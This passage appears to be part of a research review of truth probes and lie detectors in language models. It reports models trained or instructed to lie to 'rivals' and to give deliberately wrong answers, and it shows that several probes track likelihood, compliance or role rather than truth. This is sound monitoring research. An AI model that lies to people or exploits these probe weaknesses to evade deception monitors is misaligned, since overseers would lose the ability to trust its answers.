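Jayabahu then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to teach Google's Gemma-2-9B to play. The trained model lied to rivals on every trial tested. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 against the truth on rival trials, with a standard deviation of 0.005 over three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The low score is what one would expect if the ally-trained probes had picked up the prescribed answer, against which they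 scored 0.994.

The ambiguity doesn't always lead to a reversed reading. Two other reward-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth. In a different Llama run, with a larger step size and batch size, the model lied reliably and its probe scored 0.056. In several models whose reading was reversed at the final layer, the ally-trained probe ranked the rival trials perfectly at earlier layers. Mallen and colleagues had seen a similar change between middle and later layers.

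Retraining the probe for every condition can also give misleading results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, without any reward training, fifteen instructions for handling rivals and trained a probe on the ally trials from one of them. This probe, kept frozen, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials in the other fourteen conditions, while probes retrained for each condition ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one instruction, the frozen and retrained probes both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080 respectively. Someone who saw only the retrained scores might conclude that the instruction's wording had reversed the model's representation of truth, when most of the difference came from the probe.

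A frozen probe can also give misleading results. In another version of the game, the prompt doesn't state the bit but gives the information needed to work it out. For example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials from the stated-bit game and applied it to this version without retraining, where it scored as low as 0.282. Probes retrained on this version reached 1.000 by layer 24.

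The main weakness of the headline result is that when the prompt states the bit, a perfect probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. Inferred bits help address this. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but its accuracy on an inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose only later, so the model seems to have computed the bit. However, no model lied reliably about an inferred bit, so the main comparison remains untested for inferred bits. That comparison is also uneven because training on both audiences used about 700 examples and training on allies used about 350, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data.

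The experiments also do not show that the model uses the better probe's direction. Adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model that had only been instructed to lie, the ally-trained direction changed the answers more than the direction that tracked the truth better. Even a large effect would have been ambiguous, because adding the same direction on every trial could simply make one answer more likely, whether or not it was true.

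### Lie detectors and role-play

The secret-bit game is artificial, and its answers are single characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of failure in full sentences. It gave three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, fifteen personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each persona had about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. The models answered every question once in persona and once as a helpful assistant, for 8,916 responses in total. The dataset includes only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly in persona, so what the models take to be true always matches what is true in the world.

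In this form of the data, each answer is correct according to its own speaker. With s as truth for the active speaker, a true answer scores a + b and a false one a − b. The difference is 2b, plus any effect of the system prompts, which differ between true and false answers and so predict the label perfectly. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers under the persona's prompt, as if the model had given them there. Under that prompt, the true answer contradicts the persona's beliefs and the false one agrees with them, so the difference becomes 2(b − a). A probe that followed only the persona's beliefs would have an AUROC near 0.

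They tested eight existing probes, one of them in two versions, and built three further datasets in which truth runs against one possible shortcut:

- Likelihood: worked examples reward false answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one.
- Persona belief: the system prompt gives a persona a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, without asking the model to voice it.
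- Compliance: the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the correct answer appears as "(13)" while the wrong one appears as "[11]".

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe's training data contrast | Separate prompts | Persona prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
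| True and false facts, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Scenarios with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
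| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the existing probes look useful with separate prompts. Under the shared persona prompt, three fall below chance and only four of the nine versions stay above 0.8. On the compliance test, all but one rank the incorrect answer in the correct brackets above the correct answer in the incorrect brackets. The exception, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, reverses the ranking on other tests.

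Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many of the probes respond to likelihood or obedience, which usually accompany truth in their training data. The compliance scores are hard to explain otherwise. But compliance can't fully explain the failures in role-play. The probe trained on facts as chat replies and the one trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt both fail the compliance test badly, yet they score 0.885 and 0.901 under the persona prompt. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passes all three shortcut tests almost perfectly but scores only 0.171 under the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other shortcuts remain to be found.

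Their own probe is trained partly on cases where the two kinds of truth disagree. In these cases, the system prompt instructs the model always to give the factually wrong answer, and the researchers insert both the right and wrong answers and label them by the facts. The probe scored at least 0.900 on the persona data in all three models, though it did worst on the fictional personas. These scores are stronger evidence than its perfect scores on the shortcut tests, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those shortcuts but included no personas in it. The persona scores suggest that a probe can still recover world truth from the activations after the model reads a true sentence that its persona would reject.

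Ying and colleagues chose the opposite labels in their pretend-dishonest data, where true statements count as lies. Their probe trained on all the data together also did well there, so it must have followed what the instruction called for on those statements. Both teams used Llama 3.3 70B, and their results together suggest that the model's activations carry both world truth and truth relative to an instruction, as the hypothesis of two separate signals predicts. But the prompts and tokens differed, so neither experiment shows that both labels can be read from the same vector.

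### A sentence that every probe gets wrong

Jansma argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no dataset could produce a perfect truth probe. Consider the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. This is a version of the liar paradox, which arises from sentences such as "This sentence is not true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, the puzzle seems to have something to do with truth itself and is not essentially about lying or intentions.

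Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps only partly. If "This sentence is not true" has score x, it should also have score 1 − x, so x = 0.5 is consistent. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because a score below 0.5 makes it true and a score of 0.5 or more makes it false.

Jansma also tried the attack on a small Qwen3.5-4B probe, trained on 120 sentences. The probe correctly classified 94% of 36 held-out sentences, as well as the sentence "This sentence is written in English". Its scores on the paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern.

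The argument does establish that no probe can be right about every sentence of a language that can describe the probe. It doesn't depend on the probe being linear, or on anything about language models. It applies equally to a human expert who must label the sentence "The expert will label this sentence false." So it gives no reason to doubt that a direction could separate true from false sentences about where landmarks are, and it has no bearing on whether a model confuses a story with reality. Jansma accepts that truth probes can be useful. In practice, the argument only means that a crossed dataset should leave out sentences about the probe itself.

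### What a sound crossed dataset needs

Shortcuts in the text are a more practical threat. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor (how well simple features of the input predict the label) and a ceiling (how well the full input could predict it). If the floor were 0.8 and the ceiling 1.0, a probe score of 0.9 would be only halfway between them. Garg applied floors based on the input text to four influential probing studies, including one on truth, and found that the text largely explained the results behind some of their claims, while other claims held up.

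In the tower story, a classifier that checks only whether a sentence's city appears in the story would get the story label right if Rome were the only city mentioned. The story should therefore mention Paris and Madrid as well. A researcher building a full dataset along these lines should also:

- Write many stories, and let each city be the right answer in some and the wrong one in others. If one story moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, another could move the Colosseum to Paris.
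- Include all four kinds of sentence after every story, in equal numbers, with the same format and the same balance of affirmative and negated wording. Leave out anything the story does not settle.
- Ask the model about each item in both frames before probing. If it doesn't answer "Rome" for the story and "Paris" for reality, a failed probe shows little. Check these answers separately for each correct answer, because a model that always gives the same one can look half right.
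- Vary likelihood, compliance with instructions and the answer symbol independently of both truth labels, or at least test the probe where each of them points the wrong way.
- Train one probe for story truth and another for world truth on the same activations, with the same number of examples.
- Keep whole stories and landmarks out of training and use them for the test. A random split of the sentences would put the same tower on both sides.
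- Report results for each kind of sentence and for every layer, from a frozen probe as well as from retrained ones.

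## How premises and passages change what a truth probe reports

The simplest way to set up a frame is to put a premise, such as "Engineers have moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome", before a statement. Two studies measured how this kind of context affects truth probes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) tracked how a probe's reading of a statement changed with the preceding premise. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without a passage in the prompt.

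### Prior, conditional and marginal readings

Schouten and colleagues distinguish three beliefs that a probe might be measuring when a statement H (their "hypothesis") follows a premise Q. A prior belief, P(H), ignores the premise. A conditional belief takes the text at its word, so it is P(H | Q) if the text affirms Q and P(H | not Q) if the text denies it. A marginal belief relies on the model's own estimate of whether Q is true:

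P(H | Q)·P(Q) + P(H | not Q)·P(not Q)

Suppose a model gives the tower's move to Rome a probability of 0.01. It gives "The tower is in Italy" a probability of 0.98 if the move happened and 0.005 if it didn't. A conditional reading is then 0.98 after a text that affirms the move and 0.005 after one that denies it. A marginal reading averages these two values, weighted by the model's probabilities that the move did and didn't happen, so it is about 0.015 after either text. For an ideal reasoner, this average equals the prior, which is the probability of the statement without any text. In a network the two can differ, because mentioning a relevant fact may help the model correctly classify a statement it would otherwise have got wrong. Prior and marginal readings both track truth in the world, within the limits of the model's information, while a conditional reading tracks what would be true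 if the text were true.

### Premises that a text affirms or denies

The experiments used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. The statements came from EntailmentBank and SNLI. EntailmentBank consists of school science questions with the facts that support their answers. One question asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and its premises include "December is during the winter for New York". The model is then given a statement that a certain answer is correct or incorrect. SNLI consists of picture captions, such as "Four children are playing in some water", which supports the statement that the children are wet. The model isn't given the picture, so it has no memorised fact to use in judging the statement.

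Schouten and colleagues affirmed or denied each sentence by adding "is correct" or "is incorrect". They avoided "not" because "Four children are not playing in some water" still presupposes that there are four children. They read the activations at the full stop after "correct" or "incorrect".

They compared logistic regression, the difference of means, contrast-consistent search and a new variant of that search called contrast-consistent reflection, which looks for a plane across which the affirmed and denied versions of a statement are mirror images. The variant converged more reliably than the original, whose accuracy varied with its random starting values. They trained each probe once on statements without premises and once on statements that followed affirmed premises.

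The table shows average readings of the difference-of-means probe in Llama-2-7B, at the layer where it was most accurate.

| Data | Training | Layer | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise denied | Contradicted, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | without premises | 19 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Science | with premises | 14 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
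| Pictures | without premises | 13 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Pictures | with premises | 17 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

On the science questions, even the output of the probe trained without premises depends on what the text asserts. Its gap between right and wrong answers is 0.40 after affirmed premises and 0.08 after denied ones. A probe that tracked only the model's knowledge of the world would show the same gap in both cases.

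The picture results are odder. A reader told that the caption about the children is incorrect loses the reason to think they are wet, but the probe trained with premises still shows a gap of 0.57 after denied captions. For the probe trained without premises, the gap is slightly larger after denied captions than after affirmed ones. Some of this gap may not depend on the caption, because the label of an SNLI statement can often be predicted from its wording alone.

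The probes also did better than the model's own answers. After affirmed premises, the difference-of-means probe trained without premises correctly classified 89% of the science statements and 88% of the picture statements. Classifying statements by whether the model gave a higher probability to "correct" or "incorrect" was right for 80% and 62%. So the activations held information from the premises that the model's output did not fully use.

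### Shifts caused by text that should make no difference

To measure how coherent the readings are, Schouten and colleagues start from the premise effect, the reading after an affirmed premise minus the reading of the statement alone. They then calculate four error scores, all as multiples of the size of this effect:

- E1 is how far a garbled premise, with random letters in place of the real ones, moves the reading.
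- E2 is how far an unrelated premise moves it.
- E3 is how far a denied premise moves the reading in the same direction as the affirmed one. It should be zero for a conditional belief.
- E4 is the difference between the readings after the affirmed and the denied premise. It should be zero for a marginal belief.

Suppose a statement scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after the affirmed premise, 0.6 after the denied one and 0.65 after the garbled one. The premise effect is 0.3, so E1 is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5, E3 is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 and E4 is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. E3 and E4 always add up to 1 when the denied premise's reading lies between the other two, so they can't both be low. These are the scores of the same four probes:

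| Data | Training | E1 (garbled) | E2 (unrelated) | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | without premises | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Science | with premises | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Pictures | without premises | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| Pictures | with premises | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The low E3 and high E4 on science questions fit a conditional belief. The pattern on pictures is closer to a marginal belief, but the model can't see the pictures to check the captions. The probe seems to respond to a caption's content and give too little weight to whether the text marks the caption as true or false.

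The high values of E1 and E2 are more troubling. Garbled premises, such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk", moved the science readings half to two-thirds as much as real ones did. Using a larger model didn't help. In Llama-2-13B, the difference-of-means probe trained without premises had an E1 of 1.48 on science questions at its most accurate layer, which means garbled premises moved the reading more than relevant ones did.

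There are some reasons to discount these scores. The "unrelated" science premises are distractors that someone had ranked as potentially relevant. One premise for a question about fog is that difficulty seeing means that visibility decreases, which arguably bears on the answer. The garbled premises don't have this problem, but they make the prompt unlike anything in the training data of a probe trained only on bare statements. Training with premises lowers the errors, which suggests that format accounts for part of them. The nonsense may also be a cue that the text is unreliable, which would fit Ravfogel and colleagues' proposal that false text lowers a model's confidence in what follows. Still, errors about half the size of the premise effect remain when the probe is trained with premises. Schouten and colleagues conclude that attributing beliefs to models based on current truth probes would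 be unfaithful, though they accept that the fault could lie in the probes or in the models.

They found no layer at which a probe trained without premises was both better than chance and unaffected by premises. Whether the text affirms or denies a premise seems to matter at later layers than the premise's content does. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, the difference-of-means probe trained on bare science statements gave supported answers an average of 0.55 at layer 9, whether the text affirmed or denied the premises. At layer 20, the average was 0.72 when the text affirmed them and 0.57 when it denied them. However, the probe was only 63% accurate at layer 9, so there was little information about truth for a denial to change. Instruction tuning made the later layers of OLMo more sensitive to whether the premises were affirmed or denied, perhaps because that training rewards a model for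 treating what it has been told as true.

### Moving the premise inside the network

In the second experiment, Schouten and colleagues changed the premise's activations but not its text. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the vectors at "correct" and at the full stop after an affirmed premise along the truth direction, towards false. They then applied a probe for the same direction to the later statement. Any change in the probe's reading shows that later tokens used the altered vectors.

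Supported statements scored lower and contradicted ones higher, as one would expect if the premise had become less credible. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for supported statements. Replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the text lowered the average by 28 points at the most accurate layer, so the shift reproduced roughly a third of that effect. Shifting along the logistic regression direction had less effect than shifting equally far along the difference-of-means or contrast-consistent reflection directions.

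The direction probably represents more than the word "correct", because each statement appears with both verdicts in the training data, so the word contributes about equally to the true and false averages. But the experiment did not include shifts in random directions, and it measured only the probe's reading of the statement, not the model's answer. It supports the claim that a premise's position along the truth direction partly determines the position of a related statement, but it doesn't show that the model bases its sincere answers on this direction.

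### The angle and length of the truth vector

Adarsh and colleagues asked whether context changes the truth direction itself. They used four instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, and four datasets, which they divided into eight subsets:

- DRUID has geographical, political and scientific claims with fact-checking evidence.
- MF2 has claims about films with synopses.
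- LegalBench has claims that a bill is relevant to a company, with a description of the bill or the company as context.
- ConflictQA has claims with generated passages that either agree with or contradict what a model is likely to have memorised.

For every statement they instructed the model to answer "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in another, and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. The dataset's label determines which of the two answers is true. The truth vector v is the activation for the true answer minus the activation for the false one. They computed it without context (v_nc) and with context (v_c), and compared the two:

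θ = arccos( v_c·v_nc / (|v_c||v_nc|) )

relative magnitude = |v_c|² / |v_nc|²

If v_nc is (2, 0) and v_c is (2, 2), the angle θ is 45 degrees and the relative magnitude is 8/4 = 2. The formula squares the lengths, though the accompanying text describes a ratio of unsquared distances.

The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers. In Llama and Mistral it began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest between layers 20 and 25. After reaching its minimum, the angle levelled off or rose again, with the rise appearing in Llama, Mistral and Qwen for political claims and for passages that contradict memorised facts.

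Right angles in the early layers are weak evidence that context rotates the truth direction, because two unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Probes for truth were also usually inaccurate at those layers. The angle never reached zero, which Adarsh and colleagues take as a sign that models keep distinct representations with and without context. But they computed an angle for each statement and then averaged, so anything specific to one prompt widens the angle. If two vectors share a truth component and each also has an unrelated component of the same length, the angle between them is 60 degrees, even though the truth direction hasn't changed.

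In the final layer, context significantly lengthened the truth vector in 20 of the 32 combinations of model and subset. The vector's relative magnitude, which is above 1 when context lengthens it, ranged from 0.85 for Mistral on political claims to 1.34 for Llama on passages that agree with memory. Relative magnitudes were larger in the middle layers, where they peaked above 1 in nearly every case.

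To test whether these changes depend on relevance, the researchers also used random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs and passages belonging to other statements in the same dataset. The passages from the same dataset are closest in style to the relevant ones. The table gives the final-layer value for the relevant passage minus the value for a mismatched one. The first number is the difference in angle, in degrees, and the second is the difference in relative magnitude.

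| Context | Llama 8B | Mistral 12B | Qwen 4B | SmolLM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical evidence | 5.3 / −0.19 | 1.1 / −0.02 | −12.8 / 0.22 | −3.4 / 0.10 |
| Political evidence | 13.5 / −0.03 | 18.5 / 0.01 | −2.5 / 0.10 | 0.4 / 0.14 |
| Scientific evidence | 4.0 / 0.00 | 5.5 / −0.01 | 2.0 / 0.04 | 0.6 / 0.08 |
| Film synopses | 2.1 / −0.05 | 5.4 / 0.01 | −5.8 / 0.02 | −0.7 / 0.03 |
| Bills | −1.6 / 0.00 | −1.4 / 0.00 | −4.9 / 0.01 | −0.8 / 0.02 |
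| Companies | −2.9 / 0.04 | 2.1 / −0.01 | −5.2 / 0.01 | −2.5 / 0.01 |
| Passages against memory | 13.0 / 0.21 | 12.5 / −0.03 | −0.8 / 0.09 | 2.0 / 0.23 |
| Passages agreeing with memory | −10.3 / 0.38 | 0.1 / 0.06 | −9.1 / 0.14 | −1.8 / 0.15 |

Adarsh and colleagues conclude that larger models register a passage's relevance mainly through the vector's direction and smaller ones through its length, perhaps because smaller models have fewer dimensions available. But they compared only two larger and two smaller models, each from a different family, so the effect of size can't be separated from other differences between the models. Their significance test also counted only cases where the relevant passage turned the vector more than a mismatched one. In Qwen, the relevant passage turned it less on seven of the eight subsets, which is also a difference in direction. The mismatched passage turned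 the vector more in 16 of the 32 combinations of model and subset. This agrees with the earlier result that irrelevant text can affect a truth reading about as much as relevant text.

A more basic limitation is that neither measure depends on which statements are true. Reversing a statement's label swaps its true and false answers, which changes the sign of both its vectors but not their lengths or the angle between them. The results would therefore be the same if every label in the dataset were wrong. The measures describe how a passage changes the difference between preparing to answer "Yes" and preparing to answer "No" when instructed to, which may have little to do with truth.

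The researchers also kept only the statements on which the model followed all four prompts. Llama followed the instruction 41% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, so the analysis leaves out many cases where the passage or the model's knowledge may have overridden the instruction.

Two further experiments did use the labels. Probes for truth were usually most accurate in the middle layers, with and without context. Steering along the difference-of-means direction switched almost every answer in three of the models and far fewer in Qwen. However, the reported figures use whichever layer and steering strength switched the most answers, and the models had been told which answers to give.

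### Text, world or a mixture

These results are evidence that a probe trained on plain facts does not measure world truth alone. Schouten and colleagues' probes responded to the frame at every layer where the probes worked (a is not zero, in the notation for crossed datasets). In the two Llama 2 models, the probes were most accurate in roughly the middle third of the layers, and their readings there on science questions were mostly conditional on the text.

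These results don't establish that b is zero. All the science premises are true, so when they are affirmed, the supported answer is correct both according to the text and in the world. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain facts carry over to questions about a supplied passage, but this finding has the same ambiguity wherever the passage is accurate. Denying the premises removes the support for an answer but rarely makes another answer true in the text, so the small gap that remains could reflect world knowledge or a text that leaves the matter open. Separating the two would take a crossed dataset, in which some of the texts affirm falsehoods.

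These results also don't show whether there is one truth signal or two. Probes trained with and without premises had different directions, which Schouten and colleagues interpreted as a sign of separate but possibly related representations. But Poulis and colleagues found that wording that adds no information can also change the direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring a frozen probe before interpreting such differences as a change in the model's representation.

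The effect of irrelevant text is a problem for both hypotheses. A garbled sentence doesn't change what is true in the frame or in the world, so part of the probe's reading must reflect something else. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites this work in warning that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found that a frozen probe in Qwen2.5-7B tracked whether the model kept its answer more closely than whether the answer was right, but the pattern did not hold in four other models.

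Neither study tested the selector hypothesis, because neither asked about the same content once according to the text and once according to the world.

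## Instructions, conversations and stories that reverse the truth reading

Besides putting a premise before a statement, a user can tell a model to give false answers, draw it into a conversation where it takes a position, or ask it for a story. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how all three affect a truth probe, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. After some conversations, the probe ranked false answers about the conversation's topic above true ones, while its readings on unrelated facts hardly changed.

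### The margin score and opposite day

The experiments use yes-or-no questions, and "Yes" is the factual answer to half of them. The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token. This gives a reading for both answers, whichever one the model would have chosen. They trained a logistic regression probe on generic questions, mostly about basic science, and kept a tenth of them for testing. Their summary score is

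margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's output before the sigmoid, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and the sum runs over all the questions.

The factual answer to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" is "No". If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a later context changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, because the probe ranks the false answer higher. If a context lowered both original scores by 4, the question would still add 5, even though the probe would then classify both answers as false. The margin therefore measures only the gap between the answers. Because it is a sum, a few questions with large gaps can outweigh many with small ones.

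In the notation for crossed datasets, a is a probe's response to the frame and b is its response to the world. A question on which the frame and the world disagree adds 2(b − a) to the margin. A negative margin means that the frame outweighs the world in the probe's score, but b can still be positive.

In the first test's short prompt, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply is that it is not opposite day and it will not give opposite answers, which is itself an inversion. Two examples follow, in which the model answers that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before this prompt, the probe separated true and false answers to the held-out questions cleanly. The gap between its scores for true and false answers shrank sharply after the announcement and reversed over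 the two examples. Gemma's own accuracy on generic facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way, and both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

Opposite day doesn't change whether sound travels through a vacuum, so the readings of a probe that tracked only world truth would not have reversed. Lampinen and colleagues think the probe had more likely learned which answer the model treats as the correct behaviour. When nothing precedes the question, that answer is also the true one, so a probe could learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* has the same ambiguity.

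They therefore trained the probe again, adding an opposite-day version of every generic training question and labelling all the answers by the facts. A probe ranks true answers higher without the prompt when a + b > 0, and on opposite day when b − a > 0, so to do both it must respond more strongly to the facts than to the expected answer. They found such a probe for generic facts, so the activations still encoded what was true in the world while the model was giving opposite answers. They used this more robust probe in the experiments on conversations and stories.

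### Instructions to judge statements incorrectly

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, tested a plainer instruction by asking models to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. The first described an honest assistant that must assess the statement correctly, the second only an AI assistant, and the third a dishonest assistant that must assess the statement incorrectly. The statements covered six topics, including cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, in affirmative and negated form and joined by "and" or "or". The tests also used number comparisons and two less tidy collections of general claims, CommonClaim and CounterFact.

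Some models followed the dishonest prompt much more than others. On affirmative statements, it reduced the share of correct labels from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 98% to 16% in Gemma-2-9B, while Mistral-7B still labelled 92% correctly. On negated statements, Llama-3.1-8B still labelled 32% correctly under the dishonest prompt, and Gemma-2-9B 44%.

Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt and layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe used the activations just before the answer to predict the label that the prompt called for. On the affirmative and negated statements, accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma under every prompt. Under the dishonest prompt, the required label is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained on that prompt can predict the label from an unchanged truth signal by reversing the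 sign of its weights. The accuracies therefore don't show whether the truth representation reversed.

Their second measurement used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers averaged each feature over a dataset and compared the averages between prompts. The honest and neutral prompts gave nearly the same averages, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in Llama. The dishonest prompt gave clearly different averages, and in Llama their similarity to those from the honest prompt fell sharply between layers 10 and 16.

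However, these averages mix true and false statements. If half the statements are true and a feature is active on exactly those, its average would stay the same if the dishonest prompt made it active on exactly the false ones instead. The comparison therefore can't detect such a swap, and the shift it did detect must include another effect of the prompt, perhaps a representation of the instruction to be dishonest. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they made no causal interventions.

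### Conversations replayed into the model

Lampinen and colleagues used part of a published conversation in which another language model discusses its own consciousness. They also had a language model write a conversation in which an assistant explains the power of chakras, the body's supposed centres of spiritual energy, and ends by describing itself as a god. They put these scripts into Gemma's context as though Gemma had written the assistant's messages, and changed the assistant's name to match. At successive points in the conversations, they asked generic questions and questions on the topic, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

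The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly. A dash marks a combination for which they gave no figure.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

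The probe's readings changed in a similar way. In both conversations, the margin stayed about the same for generic questions but fell below zero for questions on the topic. The labels for the consciousness questions are open to dispute because they treat the model's lack of experiences as a fact. The researchers added the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous, and the reversal was just as clear there.

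The model's answers separated affected from unaffected questions less sharply than the readings did. After the conversation in which the assistant calls itself a god, accuracy on questions such as "Are you a large language model?" fell from 90.0% to 63.3%. The small loss on generic facts is in the direction that Ravfogel and colleagues predict, since they expect false text to weaken a model's reliance on everything it has memorised. But their account doesn't explain why the readings reverse on one topic and not on the others.

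Training the probe on opposite-day examples did not make it robust to the conversations. The earlier version, trained without those examples, gave similar results in both conversations. A conversation must therefore change the activations differently from the opposite-day prompt, or the new probe would have been robust to conversations too.

The reversal appeared around layers 24 to 26, the first layers where a probe could classify generic facts reliably, and persisted through the later layers. The researchers chose the layer for their main results partly by how well the probe classified generic questions after these same conversations, a choice that favours stable readings on generic facts. However, the order of the conditions was the same at every layer they examined.

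The researchers repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, and changed the user's messages only where those replies required it. The readings on consciousness reversed in much the same way, so the reversal did not depend on another author's script.

Smaller models changed less. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal in both conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. Size itself could explain this, or the smallest model may make poorer use of a long context. The researchers could not repeat the comparison in Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

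Training probes without truth labels gave worse results. The researchers ran contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method, 100 times on Gemma 3 27B and kept the 70 probes that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions with no preceding conversation. After a conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on generic questions. On questions about the conversation's topic, they usually started above chance and ended at or below it.

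### Playing a part and telling a story

In another script, two copies of a language model argue, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After the first few turns, the probe's readings on consciousness swung back and forth as Gemma switched between the two roles. By then the context contained both sides' arguments, so a steady build-up of claims for one view can't explain the swings. They could depend on which role Gemma is playing, but the latest message changes at the same time and may contribute.

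A change of role also moved the readings back after the chakras conversation. The researchers added one exchange in which the user tells the model it has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies. The model criticises what it said earlier. The margin for questions about chakras moved much of the way back towards zero but stayed negative. The margin for generic facts unexpectedly fell too, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a probe's margin can shrink without a matching change in the model's answers.

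Stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did. In these prompts, the user asks for a science fiction story and the assistant replies with one that the researchers had generated with another model and edited. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun hardly changed the readings. A second story, about a language model also called Gemma that becomes conscious, changed them somewhat more.

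Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the readings change more when the context implies that the model has played a part than when the pretence is explicit. One possible reason is that the story has ended by the time the question arrives. The speaker is again an assistant that has just written some fiction, so a plain question about the sun is most naturally about the real one. In the chakras conversation, the role-play is still going on. The user is questioning a character who has been asserting these claims, and a factual answer would contradict the model's own earlier messages.

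If this is right, the active frame is reality after the story and the character's view during the role-play, and the readings follow it in both cases, as the hypothesis of a single truth signal predicts. But the stories don't test what happens inside a fictional frame, because none of the questions were about what was true in the story. In the running example, this would be like asking, after the novel has ended, where the Eiffel Tower really is, but not where it is in the novel.

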